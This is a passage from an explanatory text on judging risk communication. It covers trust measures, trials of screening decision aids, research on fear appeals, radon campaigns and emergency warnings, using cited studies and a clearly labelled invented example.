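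effect on action = effect on intention × (share of intenders who act − share of non-intenders who act)

The term in brackets is less than one unless everyone who intends to act does so and nobody else does, so the effect shrinks. The formula assumes that newly persuaded people are as likely to act as those who already meant to. Their intention is probably weaker, which would shrink the effect further.

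Self-reports tend to fall in between. Some people misremember, and others say they tested because it sounds responsible. A campaign can add to this exaggeration by teaching people which answer sounds responsible. People who did nothing may also be less likely to return the questionnaire. An effect that looks sizeable in self-reports can therefore be smaller in official records.

Observed action is the best evidence that behaviour changed, but it has limits. Researchers can't easily watch thousands of households test their smoke alarms. The behaviour they can observe may be only a step towards the benefit; testing a home for radon, for example, doesn't remove the radon. A database entry recording an action also doesn't show whether the person felt pressured or would make the same choice again. Intention is sometimes a better measure of a leaflet's effect, because it doesn't depend on whether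 the clinic had free appointments.

### Trust in a message and trust in an institution

Surveys of trust commonly cover competence, care and honesty. A questionnaire about a water company might ask people how far they agree that it knows how to keep water clean, that it cares about people like them, and that it would tell them if something went wrong. Averaging the three answers hides differences that call for different remedies. Customers who doubt the company's competence may want better engineers, while those who doubt its honesty may want an outside inspector. But if everyone who rates the company highly for honesty also rates it highly for competence and care, people may be reporting a single general impression, and the separate scores add little.

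Believing a message is different from trusting the institution that sent it. Defra Science Advisory Council's *Communicating Risk* (2017), written by social scientists for the British environment department, gives the example of fracking. Experts may judge that the chance of harm is small at well-regulated sites. A resident can accept that estimate and still doubt that the site near her house will be well regulated, and her judgement of the regulator may matter more for her safety. People may also believe a company they distrust because it has admitted a fault in its own product. A survey with only the question "Do you believe this leaflet?" would miss the distrust in both cases.

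This example also shows why experts can't treat distrust as a simple error. The Defra Science Advisory Council points out that lay people's views of a risk may rest on reasonable judgements about how expert institutions behave. People who live near rivers, for instance, consider both how high the water may rise and how reliable the flood protection authorities are.

A trust score measures how much people trust the company, but not whether it has earned that trust. By O'Neill's standard, a higher score is not a success if the company has been hiding failed tests. To judge whether trust is deserved, researchers need separate evidence of how the company performs, such as inspection records. They could then ask people how much they trust a company that performs well and one that performs badly. A communication that widened the gap in favour of the better company would have done some good, even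 if average trust fell, because it would have helped people tell the two apart.

Independent evidence of this kind is expensive, and often nobody has it. Inspectors can count failed water samples, but they can't easily score an agency's honesty, because the records won't show what it has successfully hidden. Survey answers about trust, like stated intentions, may not match behaviour. Someone may tell an interviewer that she trusts the water company and still buy bottled water.

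### Agreement, acceptance and fairness

The simplest measure of conflict resolution is agreement, for example whether the parties sign a deal or their survey answers move closer together. An organiser can produce agreement by not inviting the fiercest opponents, so the measure means little unless one also knows who took part. Agreement may also be an unrealistic goal for people whose interests conflict.

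Acceptance is a more modest goal. A resident who voted against an incinerator may decide not to fight it in court. Researchers can measure acceptance by counting lawsuits and protests or by asking people whether they will go along with the decision. But a count of lawsuits doesn't show whether the resident thinks the decision is legitimate or has run out of money for lawyers.

Researchers can help to separate these cases by asking people whether they had a proper chance to speak, whether the organisers listened and whether the same rules applied to everyone. The most informative answers come from the losing side, because the winners have an obvious reason to think well of the process. But even the losers can be mistaken, since a skilful chairman can make people feel heard at a meeting held after the decision has been made in private.

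In 2000 Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer proposed nine criteria for judging public participation by more than how participants feel. The first five in the table concern whether the wider public is likely to accept the exercise, and the other four whether it is well run.

| Criterion | What an evaluator would ask |
|---|---|
| Representativeness | Do the participants broadly reflect the people whom the decision affects? |
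| Independence | Do the organisers run the exercise without bias towards its sponsor? |
| Early involvement | Do participants join while the important choices are still open? |
| Influence | Does the result make a real difference to policy? |
| Transparency | Can outsiders see what is going on and how participants reach decisions? |
| Access to resources | Do participants have the information, experts and time they need? |
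| Task definition | Do they know exactly what their task is? |
| Structured decision-making | Do they have a sound way of reaching a decision and showing how they reached it? |
| Cost-effectiveness | Is the exercise worth what it costs? |

To apply such criteria, evaluators have to turn a word like "influence" into questions with usable answers. *Analysis of a normative framework* (2008) describes how researchers did this for "GM Nation?", a British public debate in 2003 about growing genetically modified crops commercially, and examines how good their instruments were. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement* (2005) separates the practical problems of evaluation from the theoretical problem of how one ought to judge such an exercise. Influence poses both kinds of problem. The government may not decide until long after the exercise ends, and even if its decision matches the participants'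 advice, ministers might have made the same decision anyway.

The nine criteria also do not measure whether the dispute ended. An exercise could meet all of them and leave the parties disagreeing as much as before, perhaps with a clearer idea of why. A private deal between a company and its loudest critics could end a dispute while failing most of the criteria.

### One leaflet judged by two measures

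In an invented example, a health service invites people to cancer screening. With its old letter, 160 of every 1,000 people invited make an informed choice and 800 attend. With a new leaflet, the number making an informed choice rises to 450, but attendance falls to 700.

Whether the leaflet succeeded depends on the aim. It was a great success at informing people, because the share making an informed choice has risen from 16% to 45%, but a failure if the aim was attendance, which has dropped from 80% to 70%. If the service has an attendance target of 75%, it met the target before the leaflet and misses it afterwards.

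These totals still leave out something that both of them should want to know, which is who stopped attending. Here are two ways in which the same totals could arise:

| Per 1,000 people invited | Old letter | New leaflet, first case | New leaflet, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend, informed | 150 | 330 | 430 |
| Attend, not informed | 650 | 370 | 270 |
| Stay away, informed | 10 | 120 | 20 |
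| Stay away, not informed | 190 | 180 | 280 |
| **All informed choices** | **160** | **450** | **450** |
| **All who attend** | **800** | **700** | **700** |

In the first case, informed refusals rise by 110, so attendance seems to have fallen because people understood the test and decided against it. In the second, informed refusals rise by only 10 and uninformed ones by 90, so the leaflet may have confused or frightened people who would have wanted the test if they had understood it. Even someone who only wants to inform people should worry about the second case. Trust could have risen or fallen in both cases, and the service wouldn't know without asking people.

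The health service may choose how to measure the leaflet's success before anyone reads it, and that choice is not purely technical. If its managers measure only attendance, every informed refusal counts against the leaflet, and their researchers will tend to recommend the version that says least about the drawbacks of screening. If they measure informed choice instead, an informed refusal counts as a success even if screening would have saved that person's life.

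Attendance is easier to measure than what people know and value, because the service already records who turns up. To find out what people know and value, it has to send out questionnaires, which many people won't return. A manager who relies on the figures already on file can therefore put changing behaviour ahead of informing people without meaning to.

The managers could avoid this by measuring both outcomes and deciding before the trial how large a fall in attendance they would accept in return for better-informed choices. With a limit of 50 people per 1,000, for example, they would reject this leaflet, but with a limit of 150 they would adopt it. People would still disagree about the limit, but they would be arguing openly about how much each aim is worth.

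## Trials that inform people before a medical decision

Researchers have run trials much like this invented one, many of them on cancer screening. Medicine suits such trials because each person invited to screening makes a single decision, usually alone and within weeks. Earlier studies have often established how frequently the test helps and harms, so researchers can mark answers to a quiz about it as right or wrong. They can send different leaflets to people at random, then measure what each person knows, what they think of the test and whether they have it. If the groups differ afterwards, the leaflets are the most likely reason. Such a trial would be hard to run on a siting dispute, because the whole town makes a single decision.

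### Three trials of better information

*A decision aid to support informed choices about bowel cancer screening* (Smith, Trevena and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial with 572 adults aged 55 to 64 who had little formal education and lived in disadvantaged areas of New South Wales. Everyone received a free kit for the faecal occult blood test, which detects traces of blood in a stool sample. A third of them also received the government's booklet, which claimed that regular testing can reduce the risk of dying from bowel cancer "by up to one third". The others received a decision aid, made up of a 33-page plain-language booklet and a DVD. Its diagrams showed 1,000 people as ovals, and indicated how many would die of bowel cancer over ten years with and without screening, how many would have a false alarm and how many cancers the test would miss. The researchers telephoned participants after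 two weeks and checked laboratory records after three months.

Steckelberg, Hülfenhaus and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of evidence based risk information on “informed choice”*, gave 1,577 members of a German health insurer, all aged 50 to 75, information about bowel screening but no test kit. Half received a 38-page brochure on the benefits and harms of each kind of screening, and of not being screened. The rest received the official leaflet, which had no figures for benefit or personal risk and covered the harms incompletely.

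The third trial tested the effect of telling women about overdetection, another name for overdiagnosis. In *Use of a decision aid including information on overdetection*, Hersch, Barratt and colleagues gave 879 Australian women aged 48 to 50 one of two booklets about breast screening. Both covered the deaths that screening prevents and the false alarms it causes, and one also covered overdetection. The researchers interviewed the women after about three weeks. *Informing Women About Overdetection in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hersch, Barratt and colleagues, 2021) reports two years of follow-up.

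The table gives the results of all three trials. In each cell, the group with the fuller information comes first.

| | Smith and colleagues | Steckelberg and colleagues | Hersch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate knowledge | 56% v 19% | 60% v 16% | 29% v 17% |
| Favourable attitude | 51% v 65% | 93% v 97% | 69% v 83% |
| Informed choice | 34% v 12% | 44% v 13% | 24% v 15% |
| Uptake | 59% v 75% did the test | 72% v 73% had a test or planned to | 74% v 87% intended to be screened; 55% v 56% were screened within two years |

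The rows allow comparisons within a trial but not between trials, because each team set its own cut-off scores. Smith and colleagues, for example, counted an attitude as favourable only if it scored at least 27 out of 30, the median in their sample.

In every trial, fuller information led more people to make an informed choice, but fewer than half of those who received it did so. Its effect on uptake ranged from almost nothing to a fall of 16 percentage points.

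### What people learned

In the Australian bowel trial, the decision aid improved only people's knowledge of the numbers. Both groups scored about 3.5 out of 4 on the ideas behind screening, such as that a test can give a false alarm. On the numerical questions, people given the decision aid averaged 2.9 out of 8, and people given the government booklet averaged 0.6. The booklet didn't contain most of those numbers, so the quiz partly tested who had received the answers. This is a fair criticism of the 37-point gap in adequate knowledge, but less so of the decision aid, because if people need to know how many deaths screening prevents, a booklet without that number doesn't inform them.

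One question in the German trial suggests that a standard leaflet can inform people very poorly. Steckelberg and colleagues asked how many fewer people would die of bowel cancer if 1,000 people took part in screening regularly from the age of 50. The right answer, one or two, was the lowest of five options, so every wrong answer overestimated the benefit. Of the people given the new brochure, 39% chose the right answer, compared with 4% of those given the official leaflet and the 20% expected from random guessing.

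In the breast screening trial, 75% of the women who read about overdetection knew that some women get treatment they don't need, compared with 26% of the others, according to The ASCO Post's *Impact of Informed Decision-Making on Breast Cancer Screening*. But only 58% of them had adequate knowledge of false alarms, compared with 66% of the others, so adding a true and relevant fact can apparently make another harder to remember. A false alarm is a suspicious result that turns out not to be cancer, whereas overdetection finds a real cancer that would have stayed harmless. Only 43% of the women who had read about both could tell them apart. *Overdetection in breast cancer screening*, which describes how the researchers developed the booklet, had identified this distinction as one that communicators needed to make clear.

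### Why uptake fell in one trial and hardly moved in the others

In the Australian bowel trial, informed refusals rose from 1% of participants to 13%, which accounts for most of the fall in uptake. This resembles the first case in the invented example, in which people understood the test and decided against it, but learning the numbers may not fully explain the fall. Uptake was lower with the decision aid whether or not people passed the knowledge quiz. Among those who passed, 62% did the test after receiving the decision aid, compared with 84% after the government booklet. Among those who failed, the figures were 56% and 74%. Readers who couldn't recall a figure may still have remembered that the benefit was small, or that they were free to say no. These comparisons are weaker than the main result, since people who pass a quiz differ from people who fail it and only 32 people with the government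 booklet passed.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the fall. Bowel screening was new in Australia and had received less publicity than breast or cervical screening, so people's attitudes may have been less settled. Participants read the decision aid at home, without a doctor waiting for an answer. The government booklet's "one third" also made the benefit sound large, so part of the gap may reflect the figure's effect on the comparison group. The official German leaflet had no such figure.

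The German participants were also unusually keen on screening. Only a fifth of the people approached agreed to take part, and 48% of those had had a screening stool test in the previous three years, compared with 36% of those who declined. Steckelberg and colleagues suggest that people who favour screening this strongly may reject information that conflicts with their views. Their main measure of uptake counted planned as well as completed screening, because Germans could wait up to ten years between colonoscopies. The insurer's records, which are better evidence of uptake, show that 18% of people with the brochure and 17% of people with the leaflet had a screening stool test within six months, and slightly under 4% of each group had a screening colonoscopy.

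The Germans were not sent a kit, so few of them had to decide during those months. Most of the Australians had a kit at home, and those who used it probably did so within weeks of reading the booklet. Information probably has more effect on uptake when people read it just before they act.

In the breast screening trial, fewer of the women who read about overdetection intended to be screened, yet two years later attendance was almost identical in the two groups. Most of the change in intention was a loss of certainty. Among the women who read about overdetection, 47% said they would "definitely" be screened, compared with 64% of the other group, and 16% were unsure, compared with 7%. Only 10% expected to stay away, compared with 6%. A reminder or a doctor could have persuaded unsure women during the two years. Some women may also have forgotten what they had read, although the informed group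 still knew more at the end.

Hersch and colleagues conclude that the booklet didn't change participation. They may be right, but their margin of error runs from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 6. That range includes a fall in participation half as large as the 13-point drop in intention.

Other trials have found mixed effects on uptake. In Italy, *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice* reports that 44% of women with an online decision aid made an informed choice about breast screening, compared with 37% of those with a standard brochure. Attendance was 84% with the aid and 83% with the brochure. In France, however, *Decision aid on breast cancer screening reduces attendance rate* (Bourmaud, Soler-Michel and colleagues, 2016) reports that women invited to the national programme were less likely to attend if they were sent a decision aid. Steckelberg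 and colleagues list earlier trials on mammography, bowel cancer and diabetes in which better information did not change uptake, and one on prostate cancer in which uptake fell.

For *Effectiveness of a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening*, Danish researchers sent a decision aid with the second reminder to people who had not yet taken part in screening. According to a summary in Physician's Weekly, the aid raised uptake by 8 points but had no effect on knowledge. It may simply have worked as a more noticeable reminder.

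These results suggest that honest information can reduce screening attendance, since the largest fall came in a trial that measured actual tests from laboratory records. They don't support the fear that most people would stop attending.

### Whether a fall in uptake does harm

Bekker (2010) warned in *Decision aids and uptake of screening*, an editorial on the Australian bowel trial, that accepting informed-choice initiatives uncritically might do more harm than good. *A decision aid to support informed choice about bowel cancer screening*, a nursing commentary on the same trial, reports that the stool test reduces mortality by up to 27% among those who use it, a benefit that people forgo if they decline the test.

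A rough calculation gives the size of the harm. Suppose 160 of every 1,000 people invited give up screening for good, and screening prevents one or two deaths per 1,000 regular participants, as in the German quiz. That would mean one extra death for every 3,000 to 6,000 people invited, or 160 to 320 deaths if a health service invites a million people. This is a serious loss for the health service, but someone deciding about her own test could still reasonably think that so small a chance of benefit isn't worth the risk of a false alarm and a colonoscopy. Both are using the same numbers correctly, and a better booklet would not settle their disagreement.

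Some people don't want to do this weighing themselves. In *Women's views on overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, women generally valued information about overdiagnosis, but many wanted to be encouraged to attend. Smith and colleagues describe a compromise called "consider an offer". The health service recommends the test and explains why. It also helps people judge whether to trust the recommendation, gives detailed figures to anyone who wants them and accepts that some people will decline. The health service is then open about trying to influence people, but those who never ask for the figures may know no more than readers of the old government booklet.

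### The evidence from 209 trials

Three trials could be unrepresentative, but Cochrane, which compiles reviews of medical research, pooled 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). The trials covered 71 decisions, including heart treatments, joint replacement and cancer screening. The reviewers compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information, a leaflet on another topic or nothing. They rated how certain they were of each result.

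| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 | High |
| Informed choice that fits the person's values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 | Moderate |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 | High |

The finding on knowledge is about as secure as any in communication research, but the gain is modest, and some of it comes from comparing a decision aid with no information. The finding on informed choices matters more for the enlightenment aim but rests on a fifth as many trials. A ratio of 1.75 can also leave most patients without an informed choice if the starting point is low. For example, if 20 of every 100 patients make an informed choice with usual care, 35 do so with a decision aid.

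The trials covered 71 different decisions, so no single direction of change in people's choices would count as success for all of them. The previous edition of the review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues, 2017), found that fewer people chose elective surgery or the PSA blood test for prostate cancer after using a decision aid. Both can do considerable harm as well as good, so it isn't surprising that some people decline them once they know the benefits and harms. The lack of any difference in regret is mildly reassuring about such refusals, although people can regret a choice only if they learn that it harmed them, and someone who skips a test may not find out for years.

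### Numbers that people can compare

Screening leaflets often express the benefit as a relative reduction, meaning the share of the original risk that screening removes. In a simplified example, 6 of every 1,000 people die of bowel cancer over ten years without screening, and 4 die with it:

relative reduction = (6 − 4) ÷ 6 = 33%

absolute reduction = 6 − 4 = 2 deaths per 1,000 people

Both figures are correct, but the relative figure would be the same if screening cut deaths from 600 to 400, so readers can't use it to judge whether the benefit is large enough to be worth any trouble. Smith and colleagues interviewed participants and found that the relative figure was also more persuasive.

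Harms need to be counted in the same way as benefits. If 200 of the 1,000 people have a false alarm, a leaflet could accurately say that screening cuts deaths by 33% and carries a 20% chance of a false alarm, which would make the benefit look bigger than the harm. Among the same 1,000 people over the same ten years, screening prevents 2 deaths and causes 200 false alarms. These counts let readers compare the two directly, and some may still think that preventing 2 deaths is worth 200 false alarms.

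Experts often give the benefits and harms of a medical choice in figures that lack a common denominator. *Effect of information about the benefits and harms of mammography*, a report on a Spanish trial, gives the benefit of breast screening as one death prevented for every 235 women invited over 20 years. It gives overdiagnosis as 11% of breast cancer cases from the population's perspective, or about 19% from that of a woman invited to screening. Because the benefit is given per woman invited and overdiagnosis as a share of cancers, readers need to do more arithmetic to compare them. Readers of the Australian and German booklets did not have to do that arithmetic. Stacey and Volk (2021), in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, list balanced information and the communication of probabilities among the 11 core subjects of the international standards for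 decision aids.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the numbers. The decision aid in the Australian bowel trial also had simpler language, more pictures and an exercise on personal values, and Smith and colleagues tested all of these together. The breast screening trial tested information on a single topic, but that information included explanations as well as figures.

### Conditions that the trials have in common

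Everyone in these trials was deciding about their own body. A person who misjudges a screening test bears most of the consequences, which is a good reason to study a 38-page brochure. A resident voting in a referendum on a waste site has less reason to study the issue, because her one vote will almost certainly not decide the result.

The booklets also relied on frequencies that researchers had spent decades measuring. Even these writers had difficulty where the evidence was weaker. Hersch, Copp and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Authors' response* that overdetection is hard to quantify and that prominent estimates of it differ widely. To make a diagram of 1,000 ovals, someone has to decide how many to colour in, and for a danger that has never occurred there may be no count to start from.

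Participants were probably more attentive than the general public. Most of the Germans Steckelberg and colleagues approached declined to take part, and fewer than half of the women in the Italian trial completed it. Smith and colleagues suspect that their telephone calls made people feel obliged to read the material, and about three-quarters of each group reported reading all of it. If a health service posted the same booklet to everyone, people might learn less from it.

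Finally, nobody in the three main trials had to choose between the figures they were given and those in a rival booklet from an organisation that disputed them. Participants could learn the figures without much confidence in the sender's fairness. In the trial by Smith and colleagues, only 48% of those with the decision aid and 41% of those with the government booklet thought the material was balanced and fair, a difference that could be due to chance.

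## Experiments with warnings meant to change behaviour

An informed refusal counted as a success in the screening trials, but it is a failure for a fire service that asks households to test their smoke alarms. Many organisations with similar aims use fear appeals, which are messages that stress a threat in order to frighten people into acting. Researchers have argued since the 1950s over whether fear appeals work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American prevention group, thinks they are ineffective.

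### Why a frightening message can lead to denial

The psychologist Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why the same warning leads one person to act and another to dismiss it. In this model, a reader first judges the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If the threat seems slight, she ignores the message. If it frightens her, she then judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether she could take it. If she believes both, she acts to reduce the danger. If she doubts either, she tries to reduce her fear instead, by denying the risk, avoiding the subject or deciding that the sender is exaggerating.

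*Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of a driver who sees a film about crashes but doubts she could leave her phone alone. She may convince herself that she can text safely, which calms her but leaves her just as likely to crash. The model also predicts that warnings will work poorly when readers can do little to reduce the danger, as with human extinction from AI.

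Many people never get past the first judgement. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) describes research in which most people rated themselves better than average drivers and less likely than average to be hurt by the products they use. Experience encourages these beliefs. A bad driver makes trip after trip without a crash and hears about accidents only when they happen to other people, so he sees little reason to wear a seat belt.

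### What the pooled experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest synthesis of research on fear appeals, pooled 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a group that received a message depicting a good deal of fear with a group that received a milder message, a neutral one or none. The researchers combined each experiment's measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour into a single effect size, d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of individual scores.

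| Messages or people | Samples | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 248 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| Message includes a statement about efficacy | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Message has no such statement | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Action needed once | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Action needed repeatedly | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| University students | 145 | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.43 |
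| General population | 45 | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.29 |

An effect of 0.29 is modest but real, and means that the average person in the frightened group scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison between moderately frightening messages and more frightening ones, the extra fear neither helped nor did harm.

Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that fear appeals work in nearly all conditions and backfire in none that they could identify. The first conclusion is somewhat too strong. In about four-fifths of the samples, researchers measured the outcome on the same day, when the message was still fresh. The participants were 23 years old on average, and the effect in the general population was about half the average for all samples, although the margins of error are too wide to be sure the two differ. When an experiment had a group that received no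 message, Tannenbaum and colleagues used it for comparison, so part of the effect may come from receiving any advice at all. Only 71 of the 248 samples came from studies that checked whether people felt afraid.

The second half is a claim about averages, and some individual experiments did produce worse results than the comparison message. In the 18 samples whose messages mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as tanning, the average effect was slightly below zero, at −0.11. The margin of error runs from −0.41 to 0.18, which is too wide to tell whether such messages backfire. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* adds that defensive reactions may be most common among the people most at risk, whom an average could easily hide.

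### The dispute over efficacy

Peters, Ruiter and Kok, in *Threatening communication* (2013), had objected to the way earlier syntheses tested Witte's model. To test whether a threat works only when efficacy is high, researchers need to measure behaviour in four groups, covering every combination of high and low threat with high and low efficacy. Peters and colleagues found only six studies that did this. In those six, raising the threat changed behaviour when efficacy was high (d = 0.31) but had no reliable effect when efficacy was low. Raising efficacy changed behaviour when the threat was high (d = 0.71) but had no reliable effect when the threat was low.

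This seems to contradict the 0.21 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for messages with no statement about efficacy, but the two results could both be correct. Readers may not need such a statement if they already know that the remedy works and how to use it, as people do with seat belts. The 0.21 also includes attitudes and intentions, which are easier to shift than behaviour. Someone planning a campaign would do well to find out what the audience already believes about the remedy.

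Experiments that tested the same threat with and without an efficacy message give mixed support to the model. In an experiment by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella, listed by Tannenbaum and colleagues, antismoking messages had no effect on intentions in the low-efficacy condition (d = −0.01) and a large effect in the high-efficacy condition (d = 0.81), with over 270 people in each comparison. In a much smaller experiment, the effect was about the same without an efficacy message (d = 0.59) as with one (d = 0.52).

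In 2014 Paschal Sheeran, Peter Harris and Tracy Epton addressed a different weakness, which is that many studies don't show whether the message made people feel more at risk. They pooled only experiments that had raised people's sense of risk. The average effect was 0.31 on intentions and 0.23 on behaviour, and it was larger when the experiment had also raised efficacy. If 10 of every 100 households would test for radon anyway, an effect of 0.23 would raise the number to about 14. A city health department might be very pleased with that increase, although about 86 households would still not have tested.

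Frightening messages may do little to change how people drive. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 experiments with 3,044 people. The messages frightened people a great deal but had no detectable effect on laboratory measures of driving. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a weak and uncertain effect in their 27 samples on driving safety (d = 0.11). This may be because people drive every day, mostly out of habit, and have years of experience that seems to show their own driving is safe.

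Newer research has done little to fill the gap. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review from 2024, covers 54 articles, 42 of them published since 2020. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured behaviour. In that study, Ryoko Sato and Yoshito Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without frightening content, and found no difference in how many got vaccinated.

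### From intention to action

In the invented example of a radon leaflet, a 20-point effect on intention shrank to a 7-point effect on action. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran measured the loss across 47 real experiments that had changed people's intentions and then tracked their behaviour. The average effect was 0.66 on intention and 0.36 on behaviour, a little over half as large. They left out experiments that had failed to change intentions, so an ordinary campaign would usually have a much smaller effect on intention, and a smaller one still on behaviour.

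A small experiment at Yale, which Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones published in 1965, suggests one reason why warnings can change intentions without changing behaviour. Students read a booklet about tetanus that was either very frightening or fairly mild. Some also received practical instructions, including a campus map with the health centre marked and the times when injections were available. The frightening booklet changed attitudes and intentions more, but it didn't lead more students to get the injection. About 28% of those who received the instructions went for the injection, compared with 3% of the others. Final-year students presumably knew where the health centre was, so the map can't have taught them much, but it may have prompted them to think about when they would be passing.

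The instructions had no such effect on students who had read no warning, so a warning was apparently necessary, though a mild one was enough.

### Brochures and instructions about radon

These steps are easier to examine with radon, because a household has to decide to test, buy a kit, use it, and then pay for repairs if the reading is high. A campaign can succeed at one step and fail at the next. Tannenbaum and colleagues include a radon experiment by Neil Weinstein, Peter Sandman and Nancy Roberts (1990), with 264 participants. Its message stressed how serious the danger was, how likely it was to affect the reader and what the reader could do about it. The effect was 0.24, but this figure covers only intentions.

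In the late 1980s the economists V. Kerry Smith and William Desvousges and their colleagues studied about 2,300 homeowners in New York State whose homes had been monitored for radon. Each household received its reading with one of six explanations: a one-page fact sheet, the federal government's guide, or one of four versions of a longer brochure. The brochure gave the risks either in numbers or in words, and it either told readers what to do at each level of radon or encouraged them to judge for themselves.

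This design separates informing people from instructing them, which few experiments on warnings do. It also tests whether people's worry matched their reading, which is a better test than how alarmed they became. Most of the homes had low readings, so a good brochure would leave most readers fairly calm and worry only the few with high readings. The fact sheet did poorly by this standard. None of the longer brochures was best on every measure, and their ranking depended on whether the researchers measured what people had learned, how well their sense of danger matched their reading, or what they meant to do. An agency choosing between the brochures would first have had to decide which of these mattered most to it.

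In a field experiment published in 1998, Weinstein, Sandman and their colleagues studied homeowners in Columbus, Ohio, who were either undecided about testing for radon or had decided to test but hadn't yet done it. Within each group, they randomly assigned people to receive a video explaining that homes in the area were likely to have high radon levels, a video explaining how to choose and use a test kit, with an order form, or both. A control group received neither. Some weeks later, the researchers asked who had moved at least one step closer to testing. The next step for undecided people was deciding to test, and for the others it was ordering a kit.

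| Treatment | Undecided people who moved forward | People already decided who moved forward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19% | 8% |
| Information about the local risk | 42% | 10% |
| Instructions and order form | 36% | 33% |
| Both | 55% | 36% |

Information about the risk from radon more than doubled the share of undecided people who moved closer to testing, though many of them had only decided to test. It hardly affected people who had already decided. In that group, instructions and an order form quadrupled the share who ordered a kit. A campaign that keeps repeating that radon is dangerous will therefore do little for people who already plan to test. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the instructions and how much from the form, which saved people a trip to the shops.

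Persuading people to make repairs is harder still. Around the same time as the New York study, a television station and a supermarket chain promoted cheap radon kits in Washington, D.C. James Doyle, Gary McClelland and colleagues followed up the campaign in 1991. Shoppers took home about 100,000 kits, which made it one of the most successful radon campaigns anywhere by sales. But many never sent their kits to the laboratory, and very few households with high readings went on to fix the problem. Buying a kit took a few dollars and a moment at the checkout, while repairs meant finding a contractor and paying far more to remove a gas that nobody in the house could see or smell.

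### Warnings in an emergency

A householder who reads about radon can spend a month thinking it over. Someone in the path of a tornado may have ten minutes. Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry's protective action decision model, which they revised in 2012, describes what people do in that time. A person first has to receive the warning, pay attention to it and understand its words. She also notices the sky and what her neighbours are doing. She then asks herself a series of questions:

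1. Is there a real threat?
2. Do I need to protect myself from it?
3. What could I do?
4. Which of those options is best?
5. Do I have to do it now?

Whenever she can't answer one of these questions, she tries to find out more by turning on the television, ringing her sister or going outside to look. This habit is usually sensible and does little harm when a danger develops slowly, but when it develops quickly, searching uses up the time she needs to reach the basement.

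The tornado that struck Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011 killed more than 150 people. The US National Weather Service interviewed survivors and found that most had not taken shelter at the first siren but had waited for confirmation from another source. Some had gone outside to look for the tornado. Sirens had often sounded in Joplin without anything happening, so people had some reason to doubt this one. A siren also leaves most of the five questions unanswered, and people who hear it have to work out for themselves what is coming and where.

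An emergency warning therefore has to answer the questions in advance. In 1990, Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen concluded from earlier disasters that it should state what the danger is, where and when it will strike, what people should do and who is issuing the warning. One clear instruction is also better in an emergency than a balanced account of the options. Someone choosing between a basement and a car as a tornado approaches has no time to weigh them, and the car is much more likely to kill her. A screening booklet, by contrast, should lay out the alternatives, because its readers have time to weigh them and might reasonably choose any of them.

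American mobile phone alerts once had a limit of 90 characters, which left little room for anything except the type of danger. In experiments by Hamilton Bean, Jeannette Sutton and colleagues, people who read longer alerts understood them better and were less inclined to put off acting while they looked for more information. The participants were only imagining an emergency, but the finding fits the model. Regulators later raised the limit to 360 characters.

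Fear also plays a smaller part in emergency warnings than in anti-smoking campaigns. The approaching danger is usually frightening enough, so the sender mainly has to make the warning believable and make it obvious what to do. People have no time to check the forecast, so their response depends partly on how much they already trust whoever issued it.

### Whether people have to understand the danger

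Before people will act on a warning, they have to understand that the danger applies to them, what to do about it and that doing it will help. For the householder who thought radon contaminates a house permanently, correcting that mistake might achieve more than any description of lung cancer.

Beyond this minimum, either knowledge or behaviour can easily change without the other. The German brochure on bowel screening taught people a good deal but did not change uptake. In 2011 Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported an experiment in which a company told its employees about free flu vaccinations at work. Some of the letters also had a space to write down the date and time they planned to go. This taught employees nothing about influenza, but it raised the vaccination rate from 33% to about 37%.

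People can become less willing to act even as their beliefs become more accurate. In a trial that Brendan Nyhan and colleagues published in 2014, some of the 1,759 American parents read a correction of the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Fewer of them believed the claim afterwards, but those who had been most hostile to vaccines became less willing to vaccinate a future child, perhaps because the correction prompted them to think of other objections. *Misinformation lingers in memory* recounts that frightening pictures of sick children, tested in the same trial, increased belief in the link with autism. This is only one trial, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found positive effects on average, but it gives a health department good reason to test an alarming leaflet before posting it to every parent.

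The experiments suggest that people act when they feel personally at risk, believe that the remedy works and that they can carry it out, and have an easy way to do so soon. None of this requires knowing how many people in 1,000 the danger kills. A communicator who only wants to change behaviour can therefore often succeed without telling people how large the risk is, and may be tempted to leave it out because some people who learn the numbers will decide that avoiding the danger isn't worth the trouble.

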